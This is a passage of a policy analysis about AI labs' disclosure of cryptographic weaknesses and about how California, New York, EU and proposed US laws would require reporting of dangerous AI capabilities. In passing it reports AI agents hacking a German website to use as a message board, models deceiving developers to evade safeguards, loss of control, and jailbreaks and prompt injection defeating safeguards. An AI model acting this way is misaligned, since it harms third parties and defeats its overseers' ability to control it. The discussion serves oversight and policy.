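| 2030 | US federal agencies | Post-quantum key agreement for high-value and high-impact systems |
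| 2031 | US federal agencies | Post-quantum signatures for the same systems |
| 2035 | US federal agencies | Complete the move |

*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports the January deadline, and *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports Google's date. In *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), the White House had also told agencies in June to remove as much quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030. Officials set these federal dates mainly with quantum computers in mind, and the dates may change. NIST said on 3 December that it would soon publish a faster timetable for retiring the older standards.

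Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own moves several years from now. They now plan to finish within seven months of their statement, so the people who know most about the problem do not seem willing to wait until 2030. Their schedule wouldn't suit everyone, because both companies probably have newer systems than a government department and spies have unusual reasons to target them. But it is better evidence of how seriously they take the weaknesses than the reassuring wording of their statement.

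For organisations that cannot move that fast, the NSA's interim advice is mostly about preparation. It tells them to list every use of vulnerable cryptography, decide which systems matter most, and require post-quantum protection in new purchases. It also says new equipment should have enough memory and processing power to handle another change of algorithm later. The agency told operators to find and remove several methods it does not approve for government use, though it did not say that anyone had broken them. Some of these methods protect websites, signed software and cryptocurrencies.

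Matishak and Martin report that the guidance suggests larger versions of established algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet upgrade. Longer keys help if a new method makes short keys practical to break, but they help much less if the method works almost as easily on long ones. Operators who don't know what the companies found cannot tell how much protection the longer keys provide.

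### How much a warning should contain

The companies and agencies say they have given defenders time to act without handing attackers a method. A few trusted engineers can sometimes repair a flaw quietly, but millions of organisations cannot replace their encryption in secret, so some public warning was unavoidable. The dispute is over what else the warning should have included.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, says researchers should at least name the affected algorithms and the extent of the weakness. The extent determines whether an attack is practical. Breaking a typical 256-bit elliptic curve should take about 2^128 steps, or some ten trillion years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second. If someone found a method that needed only 2^100 steps, cryptographers would call the curve broken because it no longer provides the security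 its designers promised, but the same machine would need about 40,000 years. A method that needed 2^70 steps would take it 20 minutes.

The official reassurance that there is no "immediate threat" could mean that nobody has the resources to exploit the weaknesses, or that an attack would take few resources but nobody hostile has discovered it yet. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government have said whether the weaknesses only weaken the mathematical assumptions or defeat them completely. An organisation can upgrade on a normal budget if the assumptions are only weakened, but it should stop sending its most sensitive data over the old systems today if they are defeated.

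Naming the algorithms would help organisations decide what to replace first. It would also tell attackers where to look, and anyone with a capable AI model could then focus it on a single target.

But within a day, people started drawing their own conclusions from the NSA's guidance. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026), an independent security expert, collects several of these reactions. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the list of algorithms to remove that someone may have found an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that works on ordinary computers. The security writer Bruce Schneier said a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken in the cryptographers' sense. Neither claim has been officially confirmed.

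If online guesses about which systems are weak are right, skilled attackers have probably read them already, while a hospital's computer staff have only a rumour that they cannot easily take to their managers. If the guesses are wrong, defenders may be replacing the wrong systems first. Withholding the systems' names now seems to do more harm than good in both cases. Whether to disclose the extent of the weaknesses is harder to decide, because an adversary who learned that an attack takes few resources would know that the search for it is worth funding.

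An independent panel could have narrowed that gap. Soghoian wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly. CIRG had just shown how this might work, but its published assessment covers only the lattice results, whose mathematics readers could have checked themselves. An outside judgement of how serious the undisclosed weaknesses are would be much more useful, because readers can't check those. Soghoian understands that the people who know the details have promised secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak.

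### Whether to stop looking

In the same week, Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, addressed whether AI companies should keep doing this research. She argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Anthropic and OpenAI quoted her approvingly in their statement and added that American laboratories "are not the only research labs". According to Reuters, both companies were then in the middle of a pause that the NSA had requested.

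The case for a pause is that each new finding is another secret that thieves can steal, and that defenders already have more weaknesses than they can repair. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast aired on 6 December that the government was right to decide how such work proceeds and who sees the results, because of its strong interest in encryption.

Goldwasser's argument seems stronger over any period longer than a few months. Two companies found weaknesses separately and at about the same time, although they haven't said whether these were the same ones. One of Reuters' sources cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If that is even roughly right, a foreign laboratory could be capable of the same discoveries before Anthropic and OpenAI have finished protecting themselves, and years before federal agencies have, although a model's general ability doesn't guarantee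 that its users will look for, or find, a particular attack. The pause also stops American researchers from learning whether the remaining algorithms are any safer.

Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering longer-lasting restrictions. The agency had shown AI companies proposed rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, let the agency see significant findings first, and limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them. It said a clearance requirement would be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when officials tried and failed to control strong encryption. Soghoian expects the new attempt to fail too, because "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

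### What the vagueness cost

Rumours that an AI had cracked RSA were circulating before either disclosure. Anthropic's lattice papers seemed to settle them, but the NSA's warning two days later revived them. On the same day, the government told one audience to act immediately and another that no widespread threat was imminent. Both statements could be true, but they were hard to reconcile without knowing what the companies had found.

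Posts by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, made matters worse. Tangermann (2026), in *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*, quotes him as saying that Cloudflare had received a briefing, that this was "no longer a drill", and that people should assume the problem covered anything using RSA or elliptic curves. He also wrote that there was time before anyone released the techniques. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, writes that Prince then walked back his warning and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines, which Shostack found "not very clear". Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the advisories and should treat the upgrade as a strategic priority rather than an emergency.

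NIST sets the civilian standards, so it might have been expected to clear this up. Late on 3 December it posted a short statement that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's research. The statement appears to refer to the lattice results. Soghoian notes that NIST named no algorithms, did not seem to address the private disclosures, and did not link to the statement from its home page.

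Investors also guessed, and Bitcoin, which uses elliptic-curve signatures, fell sharply while shares in security companies rose sharply. Tangermann reports rises of more than 10% for Cloudflare and more than 5% for Anthropic. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), by Saturday the government and the two AI companies were coordinating their statements to calm people down, and a US official had said that nobody needed to hoard food.

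Secrecy did not cause all of this, since a precise announcement that someone had weakened elliptic curves would probably have hurt bitcoin at least as much. The more avoidable harm is bad decisions by the people who run computer systems. Soghoian fears that a hasty upgrade, without years of planning and testing, could knock out important services. Operators could also make the opposite mistake. Someone who read on Monday that an AI had attacked the post-quantum standards, and on Wednesday that AI had weakened encryption, could reasonably have concluded that the new algorithms were the broken ones and put off adopting them. The government could have prevented that confusion by stating on 2 December that the lattice papers were a different matter, as Anthropic and OpenAI did three days later.

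### Users outside the United States

Banks in Lagos and Chicago may rely on the same algorithms, and both need the same warning. Anthropic and OpenAI sell their products around the world, but they mention telling only the US government. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirming that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". He said it concerned algorithms in current use and posed no immediate threat. No public account identifies which other countries, if any, received a briefing.

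Everyone else learned of the problem on 2 December from advice written for American classified networks. That was fair in one way, since most Americans got no more detail than foreigners did. But the American government knows what the weaknesses are while it decides which of its systems to protect first, and most other governments have to guess what they are.

The NSA's other work makes this harder to accept, because part of its job is to read foreigners' messages, and a secret weakness in the encryption they use helps it do so. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, but concedes that only people with access to classified information can say. The US government has a formal procedure for weighing such secrets against public safety, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, but he considers it biased. In the agency's defence, it urged people to abandon the vulnerable systems,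 which it would probably not have done if it mainly wanted to keep reading the messages sent through them.

Telling every government in the world privately would have amounted to telling attackers. Foreign users were still owed the same useful facts as American users, at the same time, and from a source other than an intelligence agency. A panel with members from several countries could have examined the weaknesses and reported which systems to replace first. The rules under discussion could instead restrict what foreigners are allowed to see. One of Reuters' sources said that some non-American cryptographers face the prospect of the US government classifying their own work, which would bar them from reading it.

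Anthropic and OpenAI have not said when they will release more. They may have good reason never to publish the methods in full, because an attacker could still use them in 2035 on messages recorded in 2026. That reason doesn't apply to the names of the algorithms, which become less useful to attackers as systems stop using those algorithms. The companies could promise to publish the names by a fixed date, such as the middle of 2027, when they expect their own systems to be safe.

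## Legal duties to report a danger or hold a model back

Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about the encryption weaknesses their models had found, but the main laws on advanced AI, passed by California, New York and the European Union, would not have required them to. Most of the reporting duties in these laws begin only after something has gone wrong. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability in testing, before anyone is hurt, usually does not have to report it, and neither California's nor New York's law forbids the developer to release the model.

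### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists four kinds: serious harm caused by tampering with a model, a catastrophic risk that comes true, a loss of control that leads to injury or major property damage, and a model that deliberately evades its developer's safeguards. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

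Only evasion can be reportable without any harm, and the statute defines it narrowly. The model must have deceived its developer outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A model that answers a tester's questions about nerve agents does not meet this definition, because it has not deceived its developer.

California's duty might not cover even a real escape. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, relays a Reuters report that OpenAI agents hacked into a German website in May 2026 and used it as a message board, and that OpenAI officials kept the incident quiet for weeks after learning of it. If nobody was hurt and the damage was small, the duty would have applied only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls.

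SB 53 also imposes duties that begin earlier. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, and for each new model it must publish a report summarising its assessment of catastrophic risks. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* adds that developers must send the state an assessment of the risks from their internal use of models every three months, and must not lie about catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its own framework can be fined, which gives some legal force to policies that were previously voluntary. But the company can rewrite the framework if it publishes the change within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic dropped most of its pause commitment in February 2026, and the law did not require Anthropic to keep that commitment.

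The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act only after lawmakers agreed to amend it, and the final text, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no such ban. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the final text as close to California's law in many respects. California's legislature had passed a similar ban on releasing models in 2024, in SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) noticed that state bills were moving away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

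New York sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours. The time runs from the developer's "determination" that an incident has occurred, according to Hochul's memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company that investigates slowly may report later than one reporting under California's law. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can also write rules, so the duties may grow.

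### The European rules

The EU AI Act comes closer to requiring developers to act when they discover a danger. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a "systemic risk". The developer must test such a model and assess and mitigate the risks it finds, even if no one has been harmed. But the duty to report "serious incidents" depends on harm such as a death or a major disruption of critical infrastructure.

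A Code of Practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Under the safety chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept. If a model exceeds that level, the developer must reduce the risk before going ahead, and may have to withhold or withdraw the model. It must also send the EU's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, normally before release.

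This resembles Anthropic's old pause commitment and shares its main weakness, which is that each developer chooses its own limit. But a regulator can now challenge that choice. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, run its own tests, and require a developer to restrict or recall a model.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product has had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. A final report is due 14 days after a fix or other mitigation becomes available, so no final report is due while neither exists. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves.

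From December 2027, the same law will require products to have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale. Browsers with AI agents could fail this requirement, because their makers admit that they cannot eliminate prompt injection. But the requirement applies in light of an assessment of the product's risks, so a manufacturer might reply that its assessment shows the remaining risk is acceptable. No regulator has yet had to decide whether that argument succeeds.

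| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for a report | Critical safety incident, usually with harm | Much the same | Serious incident with harm; also a risk report for each new model | Vulnerability that attackers are exploiting |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; risk report normally due before release | 24 hours, 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix or mitigation |
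| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office | National response team and the EU cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
| What stays confidential | Incident reports; redacted parts of published documents | Redacted parts of published documents | Full risk report, with at most a summary for the public | Technical details, which the national team may delay sharing |
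| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 2.5% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Can it forbid release? | No | No | Yes | Yes, for insecure products, from December 2027 |

The penalties differ even more than the table suggests. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in $1 million in under 11 minutes, while its maximum fine under the AI Act would be $1.5 billion.

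### One finding under four laws

Suppose a large American developer is testing an unreleased model in February 2027. A staff chemist finds that the model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and that a simple jailbreak defeats every safeguard the company has. Release is six weeks away, and nobody outside the company knows about the problem.

California does not require an incident report, because no incident has occurred. The company might have to mention the finding in its next quarterly assessment, but that assessment covers the risks of internal use, and the company's lawyers could argue that it need not cover a danger from future customers. If the company releases the model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and cannot claim that the safeguards work. It may still sell the model while honestly disclosing why it is dangerous, as long as the company's own framework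 allows the release.

The outcome is almost the same in New York, where the 72-hour reporting period never begins. The Cyber Resilience Act doesn't apply either, since no attacker has exploited a flaw.

The AI Act is the only one of the four that would probably keep the model off the European market. Chemical weapons are among the risks that every signatory of the code must assess, and a company could hardly call the risk acceptable when its safeguards fail so easily. But the company doesn't have to tell the AI Office about the result immediately. If it cancels the European launch, the AI Office may never receive a risk report, and the company could still sell the model to Americans.

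The developer would therefore not have to tell any government about the danger during those six weeks. If someone stole the model's weights in the third week, California would require a report only once the theft had led to death or injury. The European code's five-day deadline for reporting serious security breaches might apply.

Laws that require people to report a danger before anyone is hurt are common outside AI. An American carmaker that determines its vehicles have a safety defect must notify the government within five working days, even if nobody has crashed.

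### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

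Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It relies on independent organisations to check developers' work and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July version defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do, counting any theft of model weights and any loss of control, whether or not anyone was injured (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). The developer in the invented case would have had to report the stolen weights but not the chemist's test. That version would also have let the government suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. It would have taken precedence over new state laws on incident reporting. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Trahan's November revision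 instead sets a federal minimum and adds self-improving AI systems to the list of catastrophic risks.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence for each advanced model before release. In the invented case, the regulator could refuse the licence until the safeguards worked. The developer would have to show that the model was fit to release, whereas usually the government has to discover a danger and prove it. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent organisations to do the testing, so the decision would depend on what they found and how candid the developer had been with them.

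The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican backer, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models both before staff used them and before customers did. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also require a company to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow, or to keep a specified level of human oversight. An evaluator might learn of the chemist's result the same week, and could act before thieves or careless employees made the danger worse.

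Most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. A free rival to Claude Mythos Preview appeared within about five months, so this delay could span several generations of dangerous models. The power to issue emergency halting orders would begin almost immediately, but Jacobs says it is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A model that nobody can use yet might not count as an immediate danger until the day before its release.

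The government already delays releases without any of these laws. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI held back the broad launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request until the administration approved it in July. Officials can request a delay quickly and quietly, but no statute sets out what they must show, how long they may take, or how a company can appeal. The bills would replace these informal requests with written rules, which companies might want after the order against Claude Fable 5.

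Companies have also lobbied for weaker rules. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill would make it even harder to legally block a dangerous model.

### Why a company might prefer not to know

A developer with no duty to report a danger may still be sued if its model helps someone commit a massacre. American negligence law generally requires companies to take reasonable care not to harm others. Under one well-known test, from a 1947 case about a runaway barge, a company is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of that harm.

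This rewards acting on a known danger, but it can also discourage a company from finding out about one. In this invented example, a catastrophe would cost $30 billion, and the company could install $100 million of safeguards that reduce its probability from 1% to 0.2%:

| Choice (invented figures) | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of losing in court afterwards | Company's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
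| Don't test; release | 1% | 40% | $120 million |
| Test and record the danger; release anyway | 1% | 90% | $270 million |
| Test and record the danger; add safeguards | 0.2% | 30% | $118 million, including the safeguards |

The safeguards prevent $240 million of expected harm for $100 million, so reasonable care requires them. Once the company has a record of the danger, it saves a great deal by acting on it. But it has almost nothing to gain by testing for the danger in the first place. If the safeguards cost $110 million, not testing would be cheaper for the company, although the public would still be much better off with the tests.

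General Motors illustrates this fear. A faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine of a moving car killed more than 100 people, and the company took about a decade to recall the cars. In 2014 it paid the government $35 million for reporting the defect late. Investigators had found a 2008 presentation that advised employees not to write words such as "defect" or "deathtrap". The company already had a legal duty to report defects, so such a duty does not by itself stop people from avoiding records, but it did give the government grounds to punish the company for the delay.

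Courts can reduce the advantage of ignorance by treating a failure to test as itself careless. In the example, if a company that had not tested lost 80% of the time, ignorance would cost it $240 million. Lawmakers can get a similar effect by requiring companies to run tests and keep the results. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act has a related requirement for accidents. It would make developers report incidents and preserve forensic records, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*.

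In 2026, Illinois considered the opposite approach in a bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or caused $1 billion in property damage. Developers would be protected if they published safety and transparency reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backed the bill, arguing in part that it would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed it, arguing that companies should not get immunity in exchange for transparency.

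The bill's supporters reasonably argued that an unpredictable multibillion-dollar verdict can deter useful products as well as careless ones. But the shield would have made the problem with records worse. Proving recklessness usually requires evidence of what a company knew, and there would be little if the company hadn't tested its model. The expected cost of ignorance in the table would therefore fall from $120 million towards zero, while a company that recorded a danger and released the model anyway could still lose in court. The required reports would help only if they forced the company to test thoroughly.

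The SAFE AI Act would instead make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That fits an agent that breaks into a stranger's website better than it fits the chemist's discovery, because a model that explains nerve agents to a murderer has done what its user asked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of another blueprint for regulation, concludes that liability without a blanket exemption would create consequences for breaching a developer's other duties, but that somebody still has to turn the principle into a workable standard.

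### Employees who know of a danger

California protects some employees who report dangers that their employer has no duty to report. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that SB 53 protects disclosures, to regulators or within the company, of dangers to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. No incident needs to have occurred. The chemist in the invented case could therefore report the danger to the state attorney general in February, and her employer could not lawfully punish her for it.

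The protection has large gaps. It covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so neither an accountant who came across the chemist's report nor an outside evaluator, who is not an employee, could rely on it. It also doesn't cover telling a journalist. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that New York's final act left out whistleblower protection and third-party audits, although the state's general employment law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to the public. Since August 2026, EU law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act.

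Employees have reason to want clearer protection. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three people. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) quotes one of them, who believed it was "for prioritizing safety" over the company's near-term interests. This is one side's account and doesn't establish why OpenAI fired them, but an engineer deciding whether to report a danger will probably think about the case anyway. That June, a federal draft bill, the Great American AI Act, included whistleblower provisions taken from an earlier bipartisan bill, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

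Whistleblowers can be mistaken, and they may reveal trade secrets or dangerous details in good faith. These risks are reasons to give them an official they can talk to in confidence, since an employee without one is more likely to post the evidence online.

### Objections to mandatory reporting

Critics worry that reports of unfixed dangers will leak, because a government office that collects them is an attractive target for spies. Some governments might also want to use the reports themselves. In October 2023 more than 50 security experts made this argument in an open letter against the draft Cyber Resilience Act, which would have sent reports of unpatched flaws to many agencies within a day. The final law still requires a report within 24 hours, but the national team that receives it may delay sharing it for security reasons.

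The early warning also needs very little detail, and the same approach would work for a dangerous AI capability. An official deciding whether to intervene has to know that the model helps with nerve agents and that its safeguards fail, but doesn't need the model's answers or the jailbreak. The risk of a leak is a good reason to keep reports short and send them to few people, but a weaker reason not to report at all, since the developer's own computers store the same information and thieves target those too.

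Over-reporting is harder to avoid. After a 72-hour rule for reporting personal data breaches took effect across Europe in 2018, Britain's regulator soon got about 500 calls a week, roughly a third of them about incidents that people did not need to report. Developers threatened with large fines would have the same incentive to report every odd test result.

Suppose an office can examine 100 reports a year, and developers make ten urgent discoveries. If the law requires a report of any sign of a dangerous capability, the office might receive 2,000. Choosing 100 at random, it would be lucky to see even one of the ten. A narrower law might require a report only when a model passes the developer's own danger threshold and no safeguard meets the developer's own standard. If that produced 40 reports, including eight of the ten discoveries, the office could read them all. It would miss two, but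 it would find far more than under the broader rule. (A developer could respond by raising its threshold, so somebody outside the company would have to check it.)

The last objection is that officials won't know what to do with a report. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a requirement for government approval is only as strong as the testing centre's ability to keep up with every release. Officials who don't understand a finding may ignore it, or overreact and discourage later reports, as the Commerce Department arguably did with Fable 5.

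That objection is strong against relying on an emergency agency with no AI specialists, but weaker against reporting in general, because governments can hire experts and only a few companies need supervision. The Institute for Security and Technology estimates that there are roughly five frontier developers and thinks government-run assessment on this scale might be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. New York will charge large developers to help pay for its new office. California can pass its reports to federal specialists.

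Letting companies decide what to report also has drawbacks. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups acknowledged that developers had made progress on voluntary transparency, but warned that it reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow". Officials may mishandle a report, but they can't act before a model is released if nobody tells them about the danger.
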